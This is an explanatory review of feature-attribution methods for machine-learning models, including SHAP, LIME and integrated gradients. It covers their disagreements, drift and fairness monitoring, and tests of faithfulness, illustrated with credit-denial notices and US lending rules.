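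TreeSHAP attributes the decisions of models built from decision trees without sampling. A tree applies a short series of tests, such as whether debt exceeds $20,000, and many sets of known inputs lead to the same result. TreeSHAP processes all of those sets together in each tree. Its running time grows with the number of trees, times the number of end points, times the square of the depth, instead of doubling with every extra input.

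TreeSHAP is exact only in that it has no sampling error. The user still has to choose what it means for an input to be absent. Sarpong and Commey note that TreeSHAP has two versions, which disagree when inputs are correlated. One uses the training cases that went down each branch, which approximates conditioning, and the other replaces absent inputs independently. According to Janzing and colleagues, the SHAP software for trees had switched to independent replacement by late 2019. A lender that installs such an update may see its attributions change even though its model has not.

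### LIME and integrated gradients

LIME creates random variations on the case, runs the model on them and fits a linear formula to the results, giving the most weight to the variations closest to the case. The slopes of that formula are the attributions. They describe how the output changes near the case, and they need not add up to the difference between the model's output for the case and its output for a baseline.

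Integrated gradients moves in a straight line from a reference case to the case in question, changing all the inputs together. At each point it measures how steeply the output rises with each input:

attribution = (input's value − reference value) × average slope for that input along the line

These attributions do add up to the gap. The method requires a model with gradients, so it doesn't work for decision trees, whose outputs change in steps.

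A simple formula shows how far the methods can differ. Suppose the output is a × b², and we want to explain its value when a and b are both 1, relative to a reference where both are 0.

| Method | Attribution to a | Attribution to b |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| LIME, using only very close variations | 1 | 2 |

The Shapley value divides the credit equally because neither input has any effect while the other is 0. The other two methods give b twice as much credit because the output is twice as sensitive to b.

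### How often methods disagree

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who use attribution methods at work. Twenty-two said they almost always apply more than one method to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One recalled a loan denial for which two methods disagreed about whether a bankruptcy had made denial more or less likely.

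The researchers then compared six methods, including LIME, KernelSHAP and integrated gradients, on four data sets. On a neural network trained on the COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the inputs in roughly opposite orders. The methods generally disagreed more on a set of 1,000 German loan applicants, perhaps because it has 20 inputs instead of seven. On news articles, most pairs gave the same rank to fewer than one in ten of the top 11 words. LIME and KernelSHAP agreed closely on images divided into regions, with a rank correlation of 0.90.

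Too little sampling is unlikely to explain the disagreement between methods. Krishna and colleagues either increased the number of samples until the attributions settled or used far more samples than earlier work recommended, and for COMPAS they computed exact Shapley values. Sarpong and Commey argue that we should expect much of the disagreement because the methods compute different quantities. Before calling two methods' results contradictory, they suggest checking that both methods explain the same output, treat absent features the same way, use the same reference and have little sampling error.

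Practitioners do not seem to settle disagreements that way. Krishna and colleagues showed 25 people pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. About a third of the reasons they gave concerned a method's theory or publication date, and another third were that one explanation matched intuition better. Choosing by intuition favours plausible explanations over faithful ones. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that different explanation methods agree about them. Staff would then not have to choose between conflicting explanations, but two methods can agree and still be wrong about what would happen if an input changed.

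### What an attribution cannot reveal about a change

Applicants often want to know whether less debt would lower their score. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that using an input's positive attribution to predict that reducing the input would lower the score can be no better than guessing.

An input's attribution does not determine how the score would change if that input changed. If a model uses only debt, its single attribution is the applicant's score minus the average score in the reference population. When both are 0.27, the attribution is zero. With $1,000 less debt, the applicant might score 0.15, 0.27 or 0.35, because the scores of people with very different debts can keep the average at 0.27.

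The theorem applies under three conditions:

- The attributions add up to the gap between the output and the reference average, and when a model simply adds up separate effects, each input's attribution depends only on its own effect. SHAP and integrated gradients both qualify.
- The type of model is flexible enough to behave in any given way near the applicant and differently elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size are.
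- The reference includes cases outside the range of changes in question.

Suppose an auditor uses only the attribution to judge whether more debt raises the score. If the auditor's rule is guaranteed to detect this effect 80 per cent of the time when it exists, the rule cannot also be guaranteed to report the effect less than 80 per cent of the time when it doesn't exist. The auditor would get equally good guarantees by ignoring the attribution and reporting the effect at random 80 per cent of the time.

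This is a worst-case result, and attributions might work better on real models, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight data sets, including one on credit approval. They tested whether attributions could show which way to change an input to raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that input at all. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and simple slopes sometimes did much better on tabular data, but not reliably. The experiments did not include decision trees, but the example with a single input applies to them too.

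Despite the theorem, the lender can still use Shapley values to say which inputs account for the gap between an applicant and a typical approved borrower. But it cannot safely use them to advise the applicant on what to change, which was one of the two purposes of the notice.

In a linear model, the common methods all correctly recover the effect of a change. In a nonlinear model, a slope still correctly predicts the effect of a small enough change. For other questions, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and running the model on altered inputs. For example, the lender can find out whether $5,000 less debt would bring this applicant below the threshold by running its model once with the lower debt.

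Broader questions take more runs. Suppose the lender asks whether any change of up to 5 per cent in an input moves the score by more than 1 per cent, and knows that the score never changes faster than the input. According to their formula, testing five randomly chosen values of the input would detect such an effect more than 90 per cent of the time, with no false alarms. For ten inputs that may change together, the number rises to about 20,000.

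*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a different impossibility result, that attributions to single inputs fail even for very simple functions of one group of correlated inputs. It proposes assigning one attribution to the whole group instead. A lender could report a single figure for income and debt together, although an applicant might find that less useful than separate figures.

### Five choices to report

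Sarpong and Commey conclude that every attribution depends on assumptions, which they sort into five choices. A method may involve only some of these choices.

| Choice | What it settles | Example for the lender |
|---|---|---|
| Value function | What it means for an input to be absent | Independent replacement |
| Reference | Whom the applicant is compared with | Typical approved borrowers |
| Path | The route from the reference to the case | A straight line, for integrated gradients |
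| Perturbation distribution | Which altered cases the method tries, and how close they are | Small random changes, for LIME |
| Conservation rule | What total stays the same as a method passes credit back through a neural network's layers | The score, shared out again at each layer |

Their ten-item checklist also includes the output being explained, the definition of an input, the number of samples, the method's known weaknesses, and tests of the explanation's faithfulness and stability. The output matters because an attribution in probabilities can differ from one in log-odds, and the AWS software offers both.

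In their worked example, a report on a credit-risk model lists the method as TreeSHAP with independent replacement, using 14 inputs and 1,000 reference cases from the training data. It also gives the correlation between income and the debt-to-income ratio, 0.71, and includes a warning that the method understates their joint effect. The lender could store the same details with each attribution in its log, so that anyone comparing two attributions can check that they were calculated the same way.

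## Comparing attributions over time and between groups

A lender that stores an attribution with every decision can look for patterns across thousands of decisions. Attribution drift occurs when the inputs that receive the largest attributions change over time. Nigenda, Karnin and colleagues (2021) describe it in *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor* as a possible early sign that a model is getting worse. The lender could see this drift within days, long before it knows how the loans turn out.

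### The ranking score

Monitors first average each input's attributions over a window, such as a month. If debt adds 0.05 to one applicant's score and subtracts 0.05 from another's, the two attributions average to zero, so monitors often average the absolute values instead. They can then rank the inputs by this average and compare the ranking with the baseline's.

Amazon's monitoring service does this with normalised discounted cumulative gain, a measure that comes from research on search engines. Write a(input) for an input's attribution at baseline. For any ordering of the inputs,

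total = sum over positions i of a(input in position i) ÷ log₂(i + 1)

ranking score = total for the live order ÷ total for the baseline order

The divisor is 1 for the first position, 1.58 for the second and 2 for the third, so the score falls more when an input that mattered a lot at baseline moves down the list than when one that mattered little does.

AWS's *Feature attribution drift for models in production* gives the example of a college admissions model:

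| Input | Baseline attribution | Live attribution |
|---|---|---|
| SAT score | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Grade average | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Class rank | 0.05 | 0.70 |

The live order is the reverse of the baseline order. The live total is 0.05 + 0.50 ÷ 1.58 + 0.70 ÷ 2, or 0.715, and the baseline total is 0.70 + 0.50 ÷ 1.58 + 0.05 ÷ 2, or 1.040. The ranking score is the live total divided by the baseline total, or 0.69. The service raises an alarm when the score is below 0.90, so this change triggers one.

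Three inputs have only six possible orders, so it is easy to check which of them would raise an alarm.

| Live order | Ranking score | Alarm |
|---|---|---|
| SAT, grades, class rank | 1 | No |
| SAT, class rank, grades | 0.94 | No |
| Grades, SAT, class rank | 0.93 | No |
| Grades, class rank, SAT | 0.85 | Yes |
| Class rank, SAT, grades | 0.71 | Yes |
| Class rank, grades, SAT | 0.69 | Yes |

The top two inputs can trade places without an alarm. Class rank, which hardly mattered at baseline, can also overtake grades unnoticed.

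The score also doesn't change when the attributions change in size but keep the same order, because it uses the live attributions only to rank the inputs. If the live values were 0.70, 0.02 and 0.01, the college would be deciding almost entirely on SAT scores, but the ranking score would still be 1.

A limit of 0.90 is also stricter for some models than for others. If a lender's four inputs have baseline attributions of 0.050, 0.045, 0.040 and 0.035, even a complete reversal of their order scores 0.92. That may be reasonable when the inputs start out nearly equal, but the score would be no lower if the last input had jumped from 0.035 to 0.30 and overtaken the rest. According to AWS's *Model Feature Attribution Drift Violations*, the service evaluates all the inputs together, so an alarm does not identify any of them and staff have to find the cause themselves.

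### Telling live attributions from old ones

*Explanation Shift* (Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues, 2023) proposed a test that uses every attribution instead of a ranking of averages. The lender mixes attributions for baseline cases that it held back from training with this month's attributions, then trains a second model, a classifier, to tell from an attribution alone which period it came from. The lender tests the classifier on unseen cases by computing the probability that a random live case gets a higher score than a random baseline case. A value near 0.5 means that the classifier does no better than chance, so the two sets look alike. A value well above 0.5 indicates a change, and the classifier's weights suggest which inputs are behind it.

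In one of their examples, a model adds two inputs together. At baseline, the first ranges from 0 to 1 and the second from 1 to 2, and in the live data they trade ranges. The outputs have the same distribution as before, so monitoring the outputs would not reveal the change. The ranking score would also stay at 1, because the two inputs have equal baseline attributions and swapping their order doesn't affect the score. But compared with the baseline averages, the first input now always adds to the output and the second always subtracts from it, so a classifier can separate the two periods perfectly.

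A monitor that checks inputs one at a time can also raise an alarm about an input that the model ignores, whose attribution is always zero. It can miss a change in the relationship between inputs. Mougan and colleagues took two unrelated inputs and gave them a correlation of 0.2 without changing the distribution of either. With 50,000 cases, a standard test on each input detected no significant change (p-values of 0.33 and 0.60), while the same test on the attributions gave p-values below 10⁻¹⁴⁷.

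*Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* compared several monitors as the data gradually changed. In the first experiment, two inputs became increasingly correlated. In the second, which used US income data, a racial group missing from the training data made up a growing share of the cases. The figures are correlations between each monitor's signal and the size of the change, for models built from decision trees.

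| What the monitor compares | Inputs become correlated | New group appears |
|---|---|---|
| Attributions, with a classifier | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Attributions, with the ranking score | 0.52 | 0.81 |
| Outputs, with a classifier | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Outputs, by distance between distributions | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Inputs, with a classifier | 0.18 | 0.95 |
| Inputs, one at a time | 0.01 | 0.99 |

The classifier on attributions did well in both experiments, but it only slightly outperformed the monitors of outputs. When a new group appeared, the simplest monitor of inputs did just as well. The classifier on inputs probably did poorly because it was linear, and a linear classifier cannot detect a change in correlation that leaves each input's average unchanged. The ranking score clearly did worst, falling to 0.37 in the second experiment when the model was a logistic regression.

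These correlations measure whether a signal grows steadily with the change, not how often a monitor raises false alarms or whether the model has become less accurate. Mougan and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot detect a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes, so it would miss the recession just as a monitor of inputs would.

The method's main advantage is that it points to a cause. The same work trained a model on Californian census data from 2014 and applied it to 2018 data from California and the rest of the country. Attributions had changed least in California and most in Puerto Rico, where place of birth was the main reason. A lender expanding into a new region could use such a result to decide which inputs to check first.

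### Splitting a gap between groups

Attributions can also help explain a gap between groups. An applicant's Shapley values add up to the applicant's score minus the reference average. That average is the same for everybody as long as the lender uses one reference, so it cancels out when the lender subtracts one group's average score from the other's:

gap in average score = sum over inputs of (average attribution in B − average attribution in A)

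The signs have to stay in these averages. In the earlier example in which 80 per cent of group A and 60 per cent of group B would repay, calibrated scores average 0.20 in group A and 0.40 in group B. Across all applicants the average is 0.22. With all applicants as the reference, the split might look like this:

| Input | Average attribution, group A | Average attribution, group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
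| Credit history | −0.010 | 0.090 | 0.10 |
| Debt | −0.005 | 0.045 | 0.05 |
| Income | −0.004 | 0.036 | 0.04 |
| Missed payments | −0.001 | 0.009 | 0.01 |
| Total | −0.020 | 0.180 | 0.20 |

Credit history accounts for half of the gap. The lender could split the gap in approval rates the same way by attributing the decision, recorded as 1 or 0, instead of the score.

The arithmetic is exact, but it does not show why the groups differ on an input. *Explaining quantitative measures of fairness*, a guide from the SHAP software project, simulates a lender whose records understate women's incomes. Women and men are equally likely to default, but the model gives women higher risk scores, and the split correctly attributes the gap to reported income. The split would look the same if women really did earn less. The remedies would differ, because a lender can correct a faulty record but not an applicant's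 pay.

A split can also reveal errors that cancel out. In another simulation from the guide, the records understate how often women default, which makes women look safer, and understate their job histories, which makes them look riskier. Women and men have about the same average score, but the split shows that one input favours women and another counts against them. Women who don't benefit from the first error still get worse scores than they should.

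The input that favours women there is a score for purchases from a particular brand. The lender measures it correctly, but the model uses it because it is correlated with sex and so helps predict the faulty default records. The guide suggests training a second model with sex as an input, only for diagnosis. In the simulation, the part of the gap that came from faulty default records moved to the sex input, while the part that came from faulty job histories stayed where it was.

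### FairCanary's comparison by quantile

Two groups can have the same average score even if group B does worse among the safest applicants and better among the riskiest. Ghosh, Shanbhag and Wilson (2022), in *FairCanary*, therefore sort each group's scores and cut them into bins of equal size, such as tenths. For each bin b,

quantile disparity in b = average score in bin b of one group − average score in bin b of the other

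The monitor compares the riskiest tenth of group A with the riskiest tenth of group B, then the next tenth of each, and so on. This requires neither outcomes nor a decision threshold. It can split the difference between the groups by input within each tenth, just as it can for whole groups. The monitor computes each applicant's attributions once and can reuse them for any pair of groups, which Ghosh and colleagues say makes it about ten times as fast as an earlier method.

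They demonstrated it on a simulated model that predicts salaries for 20,000 job seekers a day. On the second day, they introduced a fault that recorded every woman as having no postgraduate degree. The gap in predicted salary between women and men went from $156 to −$8,677, and the split attributed most of it to education. The gap is puzzlingly large, though. A fifth of the job seekers have a postgraduate degree, which adds $20,000 to the predicted salary, so the fault should have lowered women's predicted salaries by about $4,000 on average. The paper does not explain the discrepancy.

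Conventional fairness measures could easily have missed the fault. Ghosh and colleagues divided women's chance of a predicted salary above a cut-off by men's. The ratio was 0.99 at $50,000, 0.85 at $100,000 and 0.66 at $200,000, so an alarm set to go off below four-fifths (0.8) would have done so only at the $200,000 cut-off.

A measure that doesn't depend on a threshold is less useful to a lender that has one. If the scores of group B's riskiest applicants rise from 0.40 to 0.50, the quantile disparity grows, but the lender would have denied those applicants anyway. A rise from 0.19 to 0.21 is much smaller, but it crosses the lender's threshold, so the lender denies those applicants loans. Ghosh and colleagues recommend using their measure alongside conventional ones. Their demonstration used a single bin, so it tested only the gap in averages, not the comparison by quantile.

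### Attributions as a test of equal treatment

Mougan, State and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Demographic Parity*, use a classifier to compare groups instead of time periods. They define a model as treating two groups equally if an applicant's attributions carry no information about the applicant's group. To test this, they train a classifier to predict the group from the attributions, and the model passes if the classifier does no better than chance.

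This is a stricter standard than demographic parity. A score is the sum of its attributions plus a constant, so if the attributions carry no information about group, neither does the score. But two groups can have identical scores and very different attributions. For example, short credit histories might add 0.05 to everyone's score in group B while low debts subtract 0.05. On US census data about income, classifiers that used attributions distinguished racial groups better than classifiers that used only the model's outputs. Education was a strong proxy for race, and weekly working hours were a weaker one.

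It is debatable whether a model that fails this test treats people unequally. In a linear model, the usual attribution is an input's weight times its distance from the reference average, so a lender that applies the same formula to everybody will produce different attributions whenever the groups differ on an input the formula uses. Even the single-threshold lender that Corbett-Davies and Goel prefer would usually fail. Someone who thinks debt is a legitimate reason to deny a loan won't be troubled if the groups differ in debt, but the census result will trouble anyone who thinks education stands in for race. The classifier can help people identify which inputs they should debate, but it can't determine whether using those inputs is fair.

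Comparing average attributions one input at a time can miss differences between groups that this test can detect. In an example adapted from *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions*, a model starts with a score of 0.20, adds 0.10 if an applicant has one characteristic and subtracts 0.10 if the applicant has another. Half of each group has each characteristic. In group A, people have both or neither, so they all score 0.20 and get a loan. In group B, everyone has exactly one, so half of them score 0.30 and are turned down. Yet the average attribution of each input is zero in both groups. A linear classifier, the kind used in the census experiments, would also miss this difference because it cannot consider combinations of inputs.

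### Drift and stability when the model is frozen

Most deployed models stay fixed between updates, so when the average attribution to debt rises, the cause is usually a change in the applicants or the reference rather than in the model. Suppose a linear model adds 0.01 to the score for every $1,000 of debt, and the average debt in the reference is $20,000. An applicant who owes $30,000 gets an attribution of 0.10 for debt, whether they apply this year or next. If the average attribution changes while the model and the reference stay the same, the applicants must have changed. The same is true of nonlinear models, apart from random error where the method uses sampling.

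A lender that updates its reference every month introduces another source of drift. If the reference average rises to $25,000, the same applicant's attribution falls to 0.05, although the score has not changed. If everyone's debt and the reference average both rise by $5,000, every score rises by 0.05 but the attributions to debt do not change.

To tell these cases apart, the lender can keep a few hundred old applications and recompute their attributions each month. If those attributions change by more than sampling error, somebody has changed the model, the reference or the software. If they stay the same while the live averages change, the applicants have changed.

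A model's performance can get worse while its attributions stay stable. In *FMMO*, Zafar, El-Sharif and Khan (2026) distorted the age and race fields in the COMPAS data and ran a model on the distorted data without retraining it. The share of people wrongly flagged as likely to reoffend rose from 38 to 70 per cent in the protected group and from 10 to 36 per cent in the other group. Age was not among the five inputs with the largest attributions before or after the distortion, so someone watching that list would not have suspected the age field.

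Attributions sometimes reveal such changes. When Zafar and colleagues added a stronger kind of noise to the COMPAS data, the top three inputs for one of their two models stayed the same, but two of them swapped places. They recommend combining attributions with other monitors, including a simple decision tree that they refit to imitate the model on the new data. This combination raised an alarm in all 22 of their tests, even one in which the model's ability to rank cases was practically unchanged (87.00 per cent before and 86.99 after). They acknowledge that they have not yet tested how often it raises false alarms.

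Stability is not evidence of faithfulness either. If explanation software named debt as the main reason for every denial, whatever the model did, its ranking score would be 1 every month, and a classifier could not tell this year's explanations from last year's. Neither monitor would find the fault, because both compare explanations only with earlier ones from the same software.

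## Testing whether an explanation is faithful

To catch explanation software that always gives debt as the reason, the lender has to compare the explanations with the model. Most tests of faithfulness do this by changing some of an applicant's inputs, running the model again and checking whether the score changes as it would if the explanation were true.

### Taking inputs away and keeping them

*ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) defines two of these tests for text classifiers, where an explanation is a list of the words behind a prediction. In what follows, s is the model's score for the outcome in question. For a denial, s is the predicted probability of default.

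comprehensiveness = s(whole case) − s(case without the named inputs)

sufficiency = s(whole case) − s(case with only the named inputs)

High comprehensiveness is good, because it means that the prediction depends on the named inputs. Low sufficiency is good, because it means that the named inputs support the prediction by themselves. A program can delete words from a text, but a loan application needs a value in every field, so the lender swaps in a typical approved borrower's value instead. For the applicant who scored 0.27, the results are as follows:

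| Reason named | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Credit history | 0.27 − 0.15 = 0.12 | 0.27 − 0.26 = 0.01 |
| Debt | 0.27 − 0.26 = 0.01 | 0.27 − 0.15 = 0.12 |

Credit history does well on both tests, and a notice that cited debt would fail both.

DeYoung and colleagues also compared explanations with words that human readers had marked as evidence. They treat that comparison as a measure of plausibility, separate from faithfulness, and say that how best to measure faithfulness is still an open question.

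### Infidelity

An attribution puts a number on each input, and a test can check those numbers too. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, proposed

infidelity = average over many changes to the inputs of (predicted change in score − actual change)²

When the lender resets some inputs to typical values, the predicted change in the model's output is the sum of those inputs' attributions. The Shapley values for this applicant were 0.03 for debt and 0.14 for credit history. A different attribution might give 0.01 and 0.12, the effects of resetting each input alone.

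| What the lender resets | Actual fall in score | Fall predicted by Shapley values | Fall predicted by the rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Credit history | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| Both | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.13 |

The rival explanation has zero infidelity if the lender tests only single resets, but twice the infidelity of the Shapley values if the lender tests all three changes equally often.

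Yeh and colleagues prove that many methods minimise infidelity for some choice of changes. Slopes do so for tiny changes, and the Shapley value does so for a particular weighting of sets of inputs. The choice of changes therefore largely determines which method scores best. Sarpong and Commey point out that if the only change is to reset every input at once, any attribution that adds up to the whole gap passes. An attribution of 0.17 to debt and nothing to credit history would pass.

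Yeh and colleagues also measure sensitivity, the largest change in an explanation when the inputs change slightly. Low sensitivity seems desirable because two nearly identical applicants should get similar reasons. Sensitivity is more useful alongside infidelity, because the software that always gives debt as the reason would get a perfect sensitivity score, since its explanation never changes. In most of their experiments, averaging explanations over similar cases reduced both measures.

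### When the tests disagree

A model might score 0.9 if either of two inputs is present and 0.1 otherwise. If both are present and an explanation includes only the first, its sufficiency is 0, which is perfect, because the first input alone keeps the score at 0.9. Its comprehensiveness is also 0, the worst possible result here, because the second input keeps the score at 0.9 when the first is removed.

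The results reverse if the model scores 0.9 only when both inputs are present. Removing the first input then lowers the score by 0.8, which is the best possible result for comprehensiveness. Keeping only the first input also lowers the score by 0.8, which is the worst possible result for sufficiency.

Naming both inputs solves the problem for either model. But an explanation that names every input would do well on both tests, and the applicant would learn nothing from it. Explanations therefore need a length limit, which brings the conflict back.

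Shanklin and colleagues constructed a four-input model for which three tests each favour a different explanation. The model is ordinary in that adding an input never lowers its score. The table rescales their figures so that scores run from 0 to 1, and each explanation lists the two inputs with its largest attributions.

| Attributions | Inputs named | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
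|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60, 0.15, 0.10, 0.05 | 1 and 2 | **0** | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| 0.10, 0.20, 0.15, 0.05 | 2 and 3 | 0.064 | **0.65** | 0.75 |
| 0.10, 0.05, 0.20, 0.15 | 3 and 4 | 0.070 | 0.70 | **0.95** |

An operator that runs all three tests can therefore report whichever result makes its explanations look best.

### One requirement with details missing

Shanklin and colleagues show that eight published tests fit a single template. Each test depends on three choices: which altered cases to try, what response from the model counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results. They sort the tests by the claim each one checks.

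| Claim | Test | What the tester does | Good result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributions predict changes in the score | Infidelity | Makes a chosen range of changes | Small squared errors |
| | Faithfulness correlation | Resets random sets of inputs, all of one size | Larger attributions go with larger falls |
| The score depends on the named inputs | Comprehensiveness | Removes the named inputs | Large fall |
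| | Area over the perturbation curve | Disturbs the inputs in order, highest-ranked first | Rapid fall |
| | Prediction gap, important inputs | Adds noise to the top inputs | Large change |
| The named inputs are enough, or the others don't matter | Sufficiency | Keeps only the named inputs | Small fall |
| | Insertion | Restores the inputs in order, highest-ranked first | Rapid recovery |
| | Prediction gap, unimportant inputs | Adds noise to the other inputs | Small change |

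Shanklin and colleagues argue that researchers have so many tests for faithfulness because it is a single requirement with some of its details missing. A faithful explanation must make an accurate claim about the model, but a bare list of reasons doesn't specify what the claim is. For example, "credit history" could mean that the denial depended on credit history, or that credit history was enough to cause it. People have to decide which is meant by looking at what the explanation is for.

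Shanklin and colleagues argue that all eight tests apply the same standard, since each compares a claim with the model's scores on the original case and on altered ones. They therefore reject the view that the tests reflect rival ideas of faithfulness, much as people hold rival ideas of fairness. They also reject the view that the tests are imperfect instruments for measuring one quantity, like thermometers that differ by a degree. Better instruments should converge, but sufficiency and comprehensiveness give conflicting results for the either-input model even when both are computed correctly.

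The reply about thermometers is convincing, but the reply about rival ideas is weaker because the template allows only tests that judge a model by its scores. Someone who thinks an explanation must match the model's internal calculation does hold a rival idea, and a test based on it would not fit the template. Shanklin and colleagues accept part of this limit by confining their conclusion to tests of attributions and selected reasons for prediction models.

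### What a denial notice has to claim

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) publishes the official interpretation of the US rule on notices that deny credit. Its *Comment for 1002.9* requires the stated reasons to match the factors actually scored and forbids the lender to leave out a factor that was a principal reason. The lender must name that factor even if the applicant can't see what it has to do with credit, such as the age of a car. However, the notice can simply say "length of residence", and the interpretation advises that more than four reasons are unlikely to help.

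These rules clearly forbid a notice that cites debt when credit history was responsible. They do not specify a test of faithfulness, because they do not define what makes a reason "principal". The CFPB accepts various methods, including comparing the applicant's score on each factor with the average among applicants who only just passed, or with the average among all applicants. Both methods require each factor to have its own score, as in a traditional scorecard that adds up points. In a model where the effect of debt depends on credit history, neither factor has a separate score to compare.

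Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed Shapley values as a solution, and the bank later filed a patent application for the procedure. The procedure names the factors with the largest Shapley values relative to an approved borrower. Shanklin and colleagues examined what would justify this and found good grounds for choosing a reference borrower close to the approval threshold, because a notice explains why the lender denied an application instead of approving it, and applicants need to know where they fell short. The Wells Fargo procedure permits such a reference, but its published example uses a much stronger borrower, at the favourable 75th percentile on every input.

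They found the use of Shapley values harder to justify. In their example, an applicant has a short credit history and high utilisation (they use much of their available credit). Together these raise the log-odds of default by 4, but neither has any effect alone. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit enquiries add 2.5, whatever the other factors are. Suppose the applicant's log-odds are 2, which is a default probability of 88 per cent, and the lender's threshold is still 20 per cent.

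| Factor | Shapley value | Fall in log-odds if corrected alone | Default probability afterwards | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 | 12% | Approve |
| High utilisation | 2 | 4 | 12% | Approve |
| Missed payments | 3 | 3 | 27% | Deny |
| Credit enquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 | 38% | Deny |

The Shapley value splits the joint effect of 4 equally, so a notice that lists two reasons names missed payments and enquiries. Yet correcting utilisation alone would get the applicant the loan, while correcting either of the named factors alone would not. If the utilisation figure was wrong, the applicant would have no reason to check it after reading the notice.

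The choice of test decides which notice looks more faithful. The next table measures both tests in log-odds.

| Reasons named | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payments and enquiries | 5.5 | **4** |
| Missed payments and utilisation | **7** | 6.5 |
| Credit history and utilisation | 4 | 5.5 |

The Shapley notice has the best sufficiency of any pair. Replacing enquiries with either utilisation or credit history gives the best comprehensiveness. Comprehensiveness matters more to an applicant who wants to know what to fix, because it measures what happens when the named factors change.

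Ranking factors simply by the effect of correcting each one alone also has a flaw. Suppose a penalty applies if *either* of two factors is bad, and both are. Correcting one leaves the penalty in place, so this ranking would attribute none of the penalty to either factor. Shanklin and colleagues offer no rule to replace Shapley values, but they conclude that a lender using them must explain why shares of responsibility should decide which factors it tells the applicant about.

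A new Colorado law partly addresses mistakes in the file. From 1 January 2027, banks must show applicants all the data that AI used to deny them and give them a way to correct errors, according to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026). The applicant in the example would then see the wrong utilisation figure, but would not be told that it mattered more than the other entries.

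### Removing inputs and retraining the model

*Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) notes that removing an input may lower the score only because the model saw nothing like the altered case in training. A fall in the score therefore does not always show that the model relied on that input. Sara Hooker and colleagues tried to avoid this problem in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) with a test called ROAR ("remove and retrain"). It ranks the inputs of every case by attribution, replaces the top t per cent with uninformative values and trains a new model on the result.

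ROAR result at t = accuracy of the original model − accuracy of the retrained model

A large drop suggests that the attribution method found inputs that carry useful information. On a set of small photographs, *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* found no drop for integrated gradients or a version of SHAP until 70 per cent of the pixels had been removed.

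The remaining pixels may have repeated the information in the missing ones, so that result may be less damning than it sounds. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* acknowledges that when inputs are completely redundant, accuracy may not fall until all of them are gone. If the either-input model were retrained without the first input, it would use the second and lose no accuracy. The test also seems to favour blurred attributions. In the photograph study, smoothing one method's attributions raised its result to match the best, and *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) likewise reports a persistent "blurriness bias".

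Retraining is also slow. Hooker and colleagues repeated each training run five times to average out random variation. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) tested eight methods at five levels of removal, three times each, which required training 120 models. Doing the same on the large image collection ImageNet was not feasible for the study.

A lender whose model has four inputs could retrain it quickly. But ROAR evaluates a method for ranking inputs by training new models, and a denied applicant wants to know about the model that denied them. So while ROAR could help the lender choose explanation software, it can't confirm the reasons on a particular notice.

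### Tests with a known answer

Explanation software can also be tested on a model for which the right answer is partly known. Julius Adebayo and colleagues did this for image classifiers in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They replaced a trained network's weights, the numbers it learns in training, with random ones, all at once or layer by layer, and compared the explanations before and after. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so an explanation that stays the same cannot depend on what the original network learned. In a related test, they retrained the network on shuffled labels.

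Some popular methods failed because their output did not depend on the model's weights or training data. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) names guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM, which both highlight parts of an image and had done well on other measures of quality. When *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) repeated the experiment, the output of methods that use a network's unmodified gradients changed when the weights were randomized.

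*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) objected that the results depend on the images. It used images that each contained two objects, such as a shape and a digit, and trained one model to identify the shape and another to identify the digit. Guided backpropagation and ordinary slopes both passed this version, highlighting whichever object the model was trained to identify. A method that fails the original test may therefore still be useful. Passing that test doesn't prove faithfulness, because an explanation can change with the weights and still be wrong.

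The lender can adapt this test to detect the software that always gives debt as the reason for a denial. The lender shuffles the outcomes of its old loans so that repayment is unrelated to the inputs, trains a new model on the shuffled data, and uses the software to explain the same denied applications. If the notices cite debt just as often, they probably do not reflect what the original model learned. The lender could also train a model on invented outcomes that depend only on income, and check that the software cites income.

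Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, examined how attribution methods behave when the text has no relation to the labels. They generated sequences of 20 words or punctuation marks and gave each sequence a random label. They then trained two language models, BERT and the newer ModernBERT, to predict the labels, ten times each from different random starting points. As expected, the models did no better than chance. An unbiased attribution method should rank each of the 20 positions as most important equally often.

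When ModernBERT was trained on random commas and full stops, simple gradients strongly favoured the start of the sequence. Integrated gradients treated positions more evenly but preferred full stops to commas. A statistical test ruled out chance for the patterns across the models, methods and data sets. The newer model was not less biased overall, and models with more bias towards certain positions tended to have less bias towards particular words.

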